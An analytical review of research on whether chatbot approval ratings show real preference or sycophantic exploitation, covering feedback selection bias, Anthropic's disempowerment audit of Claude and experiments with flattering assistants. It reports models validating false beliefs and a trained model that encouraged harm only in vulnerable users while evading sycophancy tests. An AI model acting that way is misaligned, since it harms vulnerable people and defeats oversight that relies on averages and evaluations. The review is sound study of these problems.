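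It isn't clear whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. In one respect, the Google data fit the common assumption that complaints dominate, since the researchers classified the mood of about 7% of users' turns as negative and 1% as positive. They suggest that programmers have to object to a bad answer to get a better one but gain nothing by praising a good one. For ChatGPT, however, Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of thumbs were positive in a sample of about 60,000 ratings where the user then sent another message. Pleased users may be more likely to click, or there may just be many more of them.

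People also choose whether their conversations enter a dataset. *WildChat* is a public collection of conversations from users who agreed to share them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that self-expression accounted for 40.7% of the non-work conversations in WildChat's Australian portion, against 11.0% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. Some of that gap may exist because Australians use ChatGPT differently from people elsewhere, but a researcher who treated the shared conversations as typical would get a very different picture of what people ask.

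### Can statistics fill in the silence?

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover the true share of good answers from biased ratings. They started with 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They grouped the prompts by topic and discarded about half of them because they fitted no clear group. They then simulated feedback in which, within each topic, displeased users were between one and ten times as likely to rate as pleased ones. Finally, they used several statistical models to estimate the share of good answers from the ratings alone.

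| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Reweighting by topic | 36.4% | 26.1 |
| Response rates for pleased and displeased users, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 22.2 |
| The same rates, without separating topics | 37.1% | 25.4 |
| Response rates that vary by topic, with weak assumptions about them | 30.0% | 32.5 |
| Response rates that vary by topic, with stronger assumptions | 54.8% | 7.7 |

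The four models with weak assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points because the log doesn't contain enough information. For each topic, it gives only the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, how often pleased users rate, and how often displeased users rate. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. The log would be the same whether 30% of answers were good, with pleased users rating about 17% of the time and displeased users about 14%, or 70% were good, with rates of about 7% and 33%.

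The successful model relied on outside information about how often users rate. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that pleased users rate about 7% of the time and that displeased users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, and they allowed wide uncertainty around both figures. The model's error then stayed between 4 and 13 points as they varied the strength of the bias.

This result is less encouraging for real logs than it sounds, because the model's two assumptions closely matched the simulation. One was centred on 7%, the average of the basic response rates, which the simulation drew evenly from 2% to 12%. The other was close to its typical value in the simulation, about 3. When the researchers removed the difference between pleased and displeased users, the successful model missed by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. The researchers say that companies can set these assumptions from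 the counts on their dashboards, but converting the counts requires guessing the share of good answers, which is what the model is supposed to estimate. They argue that their wide margins absorb a bad guess. Even so, the model's 95% intervals were typically about 40 points wide, far too wide to detect a six-point rise.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality when the actual figure was 83%, but their source is an earlier technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. Their own experiment uses only simulated users who never misjudge an answer, so it doesn't cover mistaken approval.

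### What adjustment leaves behind

Reweighting works well when the log records the groups that matter. In the opening example, a developer who can distinguish advice requests from professional requests can reweight the ratings to the old 40:60 mix, get 70% approval again and conclude that neither group changed.

Now suppose the log labels requests only as "advice" or "professional", and that advice seekers who want reassurance approve 95% of the time, while those who want criticism approve 75% of the time. If each kind makes up half of the advice group at first, the group's approval is 85%. If reassurance seekers grow to 80% of the group, its approval rises to 91%. A developer who adjusts for topic still sees a six-point gain among advice seekers, which looks the same as if people had come to like the new answers more. Finer labels would catch this case, but users could always differ in some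 way that even the finest labels miss. Adjusting for topic alone also fell short in Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, where it left 26 of the 36 points of error in place.

Following only long-standing users doesn't solve the problem either, because the same people can make different requests over time. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT's users by when they had signed up and found that the shift away from work came mainly from people changing what they did, not from new arrivals. The share of non-work messages among the earliest group closely followed the share among all users.

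Even when a trait is recorded, its measured value can depend on the method used. In the 2025 paper, information seeking rises from 14% to 24% in the year after July 2024. Signals uses the same classifier instructions but, as Search Engine Journal notes, shows a rise from only 16.7% to 18.3% by June 2025. The two sampled messages differently, which may or may not explain the discrepancy. A developer adjusting for topic would make a much larger correction with the paper's figures than with those from Signals.

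### When critics leave

A model can also change who rates it by driving away users who dislike its answers. Suppose 100 people use the assistant, and 70 approve of its answers while 30 find them cloying. If eight of the 30 leave, 70 of the remaining 92 users approve, so approval rises from 70% to 76%.

The Google study offers weak evidence that this happens. Nam and colleagues compared users' mood in one four-week period with whether they came back in the next. Users who didn't return tended to have written more negative messages, although the correlation was weak (0.15) and many other things affect whether a programmer keeps using a tool. Han and colleagues found that, at Meta, new users who gave more hearts were also more likely to stay. Neither finding shows that flattery in particular makes people leave.

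Losing existing users would normally be a warning, but rapid growth can hide the loss. ChatGPT's daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion in the year to June 2025. With growth that fast, the departure of a few annoyed regular users would not show in the totals, and newcomers who had heard that the assistant was friendly might replace them.

Departures also complicate the advice to run A/B tests for longer. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on the first day. After three months, more people who dislike flattery may have left the group with the flattering version, so its average approval rises while the other group's stays the same. The company can reduce this problem by counting everyone it originally assigned and reporting how many left each version, but it still won't have ratings from the people who left.

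### A harmed minority inside a healthy average

Average approval can rise because the mix of raters changes, even if each group gives the same ratings as before. It can also barely move while the assistant treats one group much worse, as Williams and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 with simulated users of a chatbot therapist. The users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave better ratings when it encouraged them to give in.

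Even when that minority was only 2% of users, training produced a model that encouraged harmful behaviour in them and advised almost everyone else properly. This still happened when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible, so the model could identify them by other cues. The model scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

A dashboard showing average approval would miss this. Even if the vulnerable 2% went from never approving to always approving, average approval would rise by only two points. A more realistic rise within that group, from 50% to 90%, would add 0.8 points, which an ordinary shift in the mix of requests could easily produce or cancel. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on population-level statistics to catch this behaviour, and suggest that developers inspect suspicious answers from the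 conversations used in training.

The users were simulated and the trained model was a small one from 2024, but the researchers argue that the result matters if even a few real users reward harmful answers, which is plausible. Breaking approval down by age, country or topic might not expose the problem, because feedback logs don't record how gullible each user is. The model could still identify gullible users from what they wrote.

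## What did an audit of half a million rated conversations find, and what could it not decide?

Williams and colleagues invented their vulnerable users, but the logs of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, include real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to pick out conversations in which Claude might be leading someone astray. In their ratings, users had approved of these conversations more often than of the rest. Both model exploitation and genuine user preference predict that result, so separating them depends on whether the data contain other evidence.

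### Disempowerment potential

The study calls a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers chose these three because each can lead people to do things they later regret. The definition is therefore similar to considered preference, and it has the same drawback, which is that a transcript rarely shows what somebody values.

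The audit therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. The paper compares this to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients believe about their health. The potential is always there, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in what the patient considers the patient's best interest.

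| Form of potential | Example | Moderate or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (false beliefs) | The assistant agrees that clicking sounds from a smart TV are signs of a spying neighbour | about 1 in 210 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user asks again and again whether she was selfish about her sister's wedding, and the assistant rules on it | about 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 |
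| Action distortion | A user sends the assistant's messages to a romantic partner word for word | about 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations in one week of December 2025. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The most common route to a false belief was sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what a third person was thinking or feeling.

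### How the classifiers worked

The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as plain coding help. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of potential. It also graded four "amplifying factors", including how vulnerable the user seemed and how attached they seemed to the assistant. "Flagged" below means moderate or severe potential.

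To check the grades, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same grade in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure overstates the agreement, because a one-level difference can separate an unflagged "mild" from a flagged "moderate". The first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have flagged.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied ratings and trends in a second dataset, made up of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

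| | Ordinary conversations | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,499,397 | 563,612 |
| Period | 12–19 December 2025 | October 2024 to November 2025 |
| Share that passed the first filter | 7.4% | 21.6% (in a test on 5,000) |

The last row shows that the filter flagged rated conversations for a closer look about three times as often as ordinary ones, although the difference in period may account for some of that. Anthropic says that people probably rate the conversations that stand out, whether good or bad.

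### How users rated the flagged conversations

Across the whole period, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. The researchers compared this baseline with the thumbs-up rate for each kind of flagged conversation, and for conversations with signs of "actualised" disempowerment, in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or a value that wasn't their own, or to have acted against their own judgement.

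| Kind of conversation | What the classifier looked for | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for any of the three forms of potential | Moderate or severe potential | Above baseline |
| User adopted a false belief | The user says they are now convinced, or acted on the belief | Above baseline |
| User adopted the assistant's values | Adoption, followed by regret or disavowal | Well below baseline |
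| User acted on the assistant's guidance | Action, together with regret or resentment | Well below baseline |

Sharma and colleagues reason that if users had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, they should have rated the flagged conversations poorly. That inference is fair, and it counts against the idea that users grudgingly tolerated such answers. They also found the same pattern in every domain, so the result isn't just due to people who ask about relationships rating more generously than people who ask about code.

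It is harder to tell whether users *prefer* these conversations, because the classifier's instructions take the user's reaction into account. They describe severe reality distortion as involving a user who rarely or never pushes back, and they assign a lower grade when the user keeps questioning the assistant's claims, since that shows independent thinking. The first filter also treats pushback as a sign of healthy use. But users who push back are presumably the most likely to click thumbs-down.

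Suppose Claude confirms a doubtful belief in 100 conversations. Sixty users accept the answer, and 90% of them approve. Forty object, and half of them approve. Overall approval is 74%, which is below the baseline. If the classifier flags only the 60 conversations where the user went along, the measured approval rate is 90%, well above the baseline. The example is extreme because the classifier will still flag some conversations with objections. Under its instructions, a bit of doubt followed by acceptance doesn't count as real pushback. Even so, this kind of selection could make a mild dislike look like a preference.

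Timing has a similar effect. The study compares flagged conversations from all fourteen months with a single baseline, although both approval and the number of flagged conversations rose over the period. The thumbs-up rate averaged 77.8% before June 2025 and 82.9% from then on. If flagged conversations were three times as common in the later months, and users liked them exactly as much as other conversations from the same month, their average would be 81.2%, 1.4 points above the baseline. Timing can't explain a gap of more than about four points, since no month's rate was higher than 83.7%. Comparing conversations within each month would remove the problem.

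The researchers also say they lack data on how users would have rated other responses at the same points in the conversation, ones without the potential for harm. They add that their analysis treats a thumbs up or down as a verdict on the whole conversation. Someone who spent 100 messages with Claude getting through a divorce may have given a thumbs up for its patience and sympathy, and barely noticed the line in which Claude called her husband a narcissist.

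### What regret can establish

The low ratings for regretted actions come closest to showing what users would say if better informed. The study's summaries describe users who asked Claude for a message to an ex-partner or a relative, sent it, and came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". So at least some users stop approving of ready-made messages after they send them and learn more.

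The comparison of ratings is less informative than it seems because the category definitions determine much of the result. A conversation belongs in the action category only if the user both acted and expressed regret, resentment or a sense of having gone against their own judgement. Few people who write "you made me do stupid things" then click thumbs-up. A man who sent a message Claude wrote and won his girlfriend back would not be counted. For false beliefs, the instructions require no regret and accept "thanks for opening my eyes" as evidence, and a user who writes that would naturally click thumbs-up. Anthropic writes that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them, but omits the regret that the classifier required before counting an action.

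The rating for adopted values is even less reliable. The researchers found no such case among the 1.5 million ordinary conversations or while developing the classifier, so the low rating depends on a classifier that nobody had tested on a real example.

The contrast does show that ratings reflect harm when users know about it. A thumbs-up in a flagged conversation then means either that there was no harm or that the user hadn't seen it yet. The timing of the rating matters because the classifiers read only the part of a conversation before the rated message. For example, a woman who asks for a stern letter to her sister and gives the draft a thumbs-up as soon as she reads it counts as a satisfied user. If she instead sends the same letter, finds that her sister has stopped speaking to her, complains to Claude and only then rates a reply, she counts as a regretful one.

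Visible regret also doesn't measure how common the problem is. In the December data, regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Roughly 13,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, so regret was visible in about 2% of them. The other 98% include people who were glad of the help, people who never sent the message, and people who regretted sending it but didn't tell the assistant. Regret doesn't always show that the advice was wrong for the person either, because the instructions count "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired", which can happen even with a good email.

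### When nobody notices the harm

Regret is little help with users who adopted false beliefs, because most of them never expressed any. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, or about one in ten of those flagged for reality distortion. One group of about 50 conversations included people who had come to believe in coordinated surveillance or vast property frauds, or that acquaintances who had died were alive and stalking them. Claude had often answered such claims with words like "CONFIRMED". People cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. Most continued to hold their false beliefs, and in the rated data, users of this kind gave positive ratings more often than average.

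This is the study's best evidence for exploitation. If the beliefs are false, the users lacked a fact that most people would want before approving the answer. Judged by thumbs ratings alone, these users would appear to be among the happiest.

The first reservation is that Opus 4.5 labeled these beliefs false based only on what one person told the assistant. That is enough to reject a secret mission from aliens, but the same group of conversations includes beliefs about a romantic interest's hidden feelings, which neither Claude nor Opus could verify. The second is that some of these people might reject the facts even if they had them. Considered preference assumes a person who can take in new information and think it over, and someone with a delusion may not be able to.

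### Why did flagged conversations become more common?

Flagged conversations made up a growing share of the rated sample from late 2024 to late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The share of users who showed moderate vulnerability rose even more, to about 4%. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August and then declined somewhat.

Approval also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, but the rise in flagged conversations can explain little of that increase. Approval had already reached 81.5% by May 2025, before the sharpest rise in flagged conversations, and gained only about two points afterwards. There were also too few flagged conversations to move the average far, since they stayed below 10% of the sample. Even if their share had grown from zero to 10%, and every one had earned a thumbs-up, they would have raised an 80%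 approval rate by only about two points. Milder flattery, below the level that the classifiers flag, could have had a larger effect.

Sharma and colleagues go through several explanations for the rise in flagged conversations and don't settle on one.

A change in topics explains part of the rise in flagged conversations. Mental health, relationships and the other high-risk domains grew as a share of the ratings, while software shrank. But flagged conversations also became more common within the high-risk domains, so the change in topics can't explain the whole rise. A finer shift in the mix of conversations within each domain could still explain the rest.

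New models could also explain the rise, which began soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and a change of model should have produced a sudden jump. The researchers suggest that new models may also have changed who used Claude, who rated it and how people talked to it.

Users may have grown more willing to confide in an assistant they had come to know. The researchers think it less likely that people's lives had become harder over the year. They can't distinguish either explanation from a third, that more vulnerable people had started to leave ratings.

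Finally, better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them, and every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the sample. The size of this effect can be estimated from the monthly rates. In December 2024, the worst month, 728 of every 1,000 ratings were thumbs-up. Removing 130 complaints about basic mistakes raises approval to 728 out of 870, or 83.7%, which is the rate for October 2025. If 40 of the original 1,000 conversations were flagged, their share rises from 4% to 4.6%. Both rates rise without any change in users' opinions, but the flagged share grows by only 15%, which seems too little to explain a rise that the paper describes as sharp.

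In an appendix, the researchers also look for a preference by checking whether a domain is more popular in the months when more of its conversations are flagged. The correlation is 0.92 in mental health and 0.83 in personal relationships, but −0.92 in software development. The high positive correlations are weak evidence of a preference, because any two series that climb steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. Talk about mental health was growing, for whatever reason, and so was the share of it that the classifiers flagged. The researchers also point out that the correlation could be positive even if users disliked flagged answers in every domain. If models became more disempowering in all domains, people might drift away from the topics where they minded most, and the topics where they minded least would gain share.

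### A preference model with no strong view

The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) to see whether training against it would push an assistant towards disempowering answers. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as a plea to confirm a suspicion or to make a decision. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to validate everything. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, without those instructions, and Opus judged which were disempowering. The preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. A preference for or against disempowering answers should have raised or lowered their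 share among the selected answers as the sets grew, but the share changed little.

That result is milder than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but the model had also learned from other data, and the prompts were artificial. A flat average can also hide strong preferences that cancel out, like the split between prompts that Shapira and colleagues found. The researchers add that their noisy grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, so the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

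The published examples show how fine the distinction can be. An overwhelmed worker who has eaten nothing by one o'clock writes "just decide for me i cant think straight". One answer tells them to stop, eat, and then spend 45 minutes on the report. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that the worker knows their own body best and asks what sounds doable. The grader marked the first as disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.84, against −0.14 for the second. Plenty of people in the worker's position would also prefer the first answer, and would still prefer it after they had eaten.

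### Short-term liking or a wish to defer?

*Who's in Charge?* allows two readings of the ratings. Users may like these answers in the moment even though they work against the users' long-term interests, or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The first reading is close to the exploitation explanation and the second to genuine preference. The abstract describes the ratings as "possibly suggesting" a tension between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment, while the lay summary on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, describes them as "revealing an important tension". The data support the abstract's more cautious wording.

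The second reading has considerable support. Users asked for the responses they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and Anthropic stresses that Claude was obliging them rather than pushing them. Under the study's definition, deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. Adults often let doctors, lawyers and spouses make decisions for them, and many would defend doing so on reflection.

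But a user's wish to defer can't justify every kind of flagged answer. It may well justify ordering the worker to eat lunch, and perhaps giving someone a ready-made message to a landlord, because those users wanted to be spared a decision. It is a much weaker justification for telling the man that his neighbours are spying on him. People defer to an adviser on a question of fact because they expect the adviser to be right, and the man would have had no reason to defer if he had known that Claude was guessing.

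Anyone who wants to test this on real ratings depends largely on the companies that hold them. Anthropic has since let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage with the privacy-preserving tool used for this audit. Such a study could compare ratings within each month and grade the assistant's answers without looking at the user's reactions. These steps would make it clearer whether users really rate such answers more highly, but they wouldn't show how the same users would have responded to a different answer.

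## Do people choose flattering answers in experiments, and for what reasons?

Experimenters decide which answers each participant sees, so they can make the comparison that is missing from Anthropic's logs. In several experiments, people gave higher ratings to an assistant that took their side. How much higher depended on the assistant it was compared with, and making an ordinary assistant more flattering than it already was did not raise its ratings.

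### Advice about a quarrel

The best-known experiments come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Science* published the paper in 2026, and the figures here are from the preprint. The researchers first compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. Among human replies that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the asker had done. The preprint puts the models' average rate 47% higher, which its abstract rounds to 50%. (Its chart shows each model's difference from the human rate, so the gap is probably 47 percentage points.)

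In the hypothetical experiment, 804 people each read one of four stories from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a reply rewritten to agree with the forum. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

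| Supportive assistant compared with the critical one | Hypothetical | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |

The percentages compare average ratings. In the live experiment, the gap in quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

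The best evidence for exploitation comes from participants' comments on the supportive assistant. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and such comments were about as common for the critical assistant. People who rated the supportive assistant highly because they thought it was neutral didn't know that it had instructions to side with them whatever they had done. The researchers revealed this only after collecting the ratings, so nobody knows how many participants would have rated it lower had they known.

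The critical assistant is a poor baseline, though, because it was instructed to condemn. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants had probably behaved reasonably and had good reason to rate the assistant lower when it told them otherwise. The hypothetical experiment is better in this respect because the forum had blamed the poster, but its participants were judging advice about somebody else's quarrel.

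Tone also affected how people responded. The hypothetical replies sounded either machine-like or like a close friend. With machine-like wording, the supportive reply raised people's likelihood of using the assistant again by about 0.8 points. When both replies sounded friendly, the published coefficients imply a gain of only about 0.3 points, and almost no gain in moral trust. These estimates are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, part of what people liked about the supportive reply was its warmth, which a reply telling them they were wrong could also have offered.

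### Choosing among three assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline. Its five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Because models tend to be agreeable even without instructions to be, a second model call removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies.

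In the last study, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of three assistants, labeled only as Models A, B and C. One was sycophantic and agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged their reasoning. Participants then picked the assistant they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

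People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say their favourite understood them best. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often said theirs was the most objective. Two of the earlier studies help explain this. In one, 228 people rated emotional support and recognition of their strengths as much more important when talking to someone close to them than when talking to an AI system. In the other, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and recognition of strengths, but no higher for practical information.

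This result favours the preference explanation more than Cheng's does, because someone who wants to feel understood and doesn't claim to have received better advice isn't obviously making a mistake. But the participants may have wanted sympathy, not agreement. Removing the validating language may have made the neutral assistant rather cold, and none of the three assistants was clearly designed to acknowledge users' feelings without endorsing their side of the story.

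The participants also chose without knowing how the researchers had instructed each assistant. A woman who feels that Model B understood her trouble with her brother might feel differently if she learned that it would have agreed with him too. About 273 people chose the sycophantic assistant, and it would have lost its majority if 23 of them, or one in twelve, had changed their minds on learning this. They might just as well have kept their choice, as people do with friends who always take their side. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would choose if told how each assistant behaves, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave the effect of such transparency to future work.

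There is some evidence that information changes people's attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic assistant and reduced their dependence on it, but it influenced their judgement as much as before. The exploitation explanation predicts that people will depend less on the assistant once they know it is sycophantic. But a warning also signals disapproval, and some participants may have been responding to that.

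### Three weeks of flattery

People might tire of constant agreement, or notice over time that it was doing them no good. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a longer study of 1,364 participants. Some had no assistant, and each of the others talked 12 times over three weeks to one assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

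Participants in the sycophantic group felt more understood than those in the neutral group from the start, and the difference grew over time. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

The 0.19-point gap is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about as much time with other people. The researchers' analysis links the lower satisfaction to a narrowing difference between how well participants felt understood by people and by the assistant. That difference was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

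If the effect is real, it gives the exploitation explanation some support, because users would be losing something that their ratings of the assistant don't reflect. They couldn't see the loss, since each person used only one assistant. It is less clear that they would withdraw their approval if they learned of it. Someone with unsympathetic relatives might accept a loss of 0.19 points in exchange for being listened to, or might be glad to have noticed how little their relatives listen.

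The same paper casts some doubt on how far agreement alone explains the loss of goodwill in Cheng's experiments. In an additional study with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng's findings, because blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise. But some of the difference Cheng found may exist because the critical assistant pushed people towards an apology, rather than because the supportive one talked them out of it.

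### Does more flattery earn more approval?

Users who simply enjoy agreement should like an assistant better the more it agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant or a chat with a more sycophantic version. The more sycophantic version differed only in having an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

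The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction raised this to 77%. Participants didn't know about the instruction, and they liked the result slightly less:

| | Effect of the extra sycophancy | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
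| Would like the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | about +5 points |

The fall in demand for the same chatbot is only weakly significant. But people had some reason to answer honestly, because for a random 1% of them, one of these answers decided which chatbot they got later. They cared more about having the better model than about how much it agreed with them.

Ordinary levels of sycophancy also did less harm than expected. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% predicted that chatting with a sycophantic assistant would push people further towards their initial leanings. With the ordinary assistant, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, participants who used it also made smaller errors than those who had no chat. With the more sycophantic version, the gap hardly changed. That version also seems to have reduced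 errors by less, although it made people more certain of their choices.

The ordinary assistant helped people decide, so it may have deserved their approval. This favours the preference explanation for tasks of this kind. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that the results may not extend to decisions that involve a person's identity or ego. They also didn't test an assistant less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so they can't say whether people would have liked it better or worse.

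*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* does include such a comparison. In one of its experiments, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with an ordinary assistant, one of two sycophantic versions or an "objective" version told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these.

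The researchers can't say whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. Participants lost confidence in their opinions after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary version. Losing some confidence may be quite reasonable on contested questions, but people may understandably not enjoy it. In a separate experiment, 198 people got help writing emails from the same four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so using a more agreeable assistant didn't visibly hurt the results on that task.

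People can also distrust flattery when it becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, followed by replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when support became excessive. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except that in conflicts in personal relationships it rose again for the most extreme flattery.

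However, the questionnaire may have encouraged this distrust. Alongside the questions about trust was one about whether the assistant was "siding with me just to please me", which most users of a real assistant never have to consider. Participants also read replies to situations that weren't their own.

In these studies, approval tends to rise as an assistant becomes less critical, then levels off or falls. This could be because people want warmth in moderation, or because they notice only clumsy flattery and would keep approving of subtler flattery that misled them. The ordinary assistants in these experiments receive close to the highest approval, where the two explanations are hardest to tell apart.

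### What users say about being flattered

Participants in experiments rarely learn afterwards that an assistant flattered them, but ordinary users sometimes find out. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025.

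Several writers withdrew their approval once they knew more. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one of them that a project would succeed. After learning that other people thought ChatGPT was deliberately designed to give such praise, this writer lost all motivation and gave up the project. Another had submitted weak business ideas as a test, and ChatGPT endorsed those too. A third complained that ChatGPT's judgement was worthless because it always conceded when corrected, even when the correction was wrong. These are fairly clear cases of exploitation in the sense used here, because the users had relied on the praise as information and rejected it when they learned that it wasn't.

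Others knew about the flattery and still wanted it. People who were isolated or recovering from trauma described ChatGPT's validation as support they couldn't get elsewhere, and some credited it with saving their lives. One writer, who claimed to work in mental health, valued that GPT-4o told people that seeking help had taken courage. When somebody criticised a divorcing woman for relying on an assistant that never challenged her, another user replied that validation was apparently what she needed.

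These users' choice is closer to a considered preference than the choice of anyone who picks an unlabelled assistant, because they had heard the objection to flattery and rejected it. But they could know that the assistant flattered users without knowing which of its answers were wrong.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the Reddit discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% negative. These figures are not good evidence that users are evenly split. The researchers, who themselves call the counts estimates, matched posts against lists of keywords and emotional words, a method that can easily misread a sarcastic "brilliant". About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, which shows that some people disliked it enough to try to reduce it. But people who write about flattery on Reddit are not typical users, and users who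 were exploited but happy with the answers would have no problem to report.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Many users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 must have heard about its flattery. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) attributes the first wave of protest to the short notice and lack of choice. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who posted under #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "robotic" and "soulless".

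Attachment was only one of the reasons users objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Other users had built their work around the model and lost it without warning, or thought GPT-5 was less creative. Many objected to losing the ability to choose, as in "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) likewise concludes that the movement was more than a preference for an older model, because users were also judging whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

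The protests show that many people valued GPT-4o, but not that they valued its flattery, because nobody offered them an equally warm, creative and reliable model that would tell them when they were wrong. The protesters were also self-selected, and nobody knows how many users were relieved by the change or didn't notice it.

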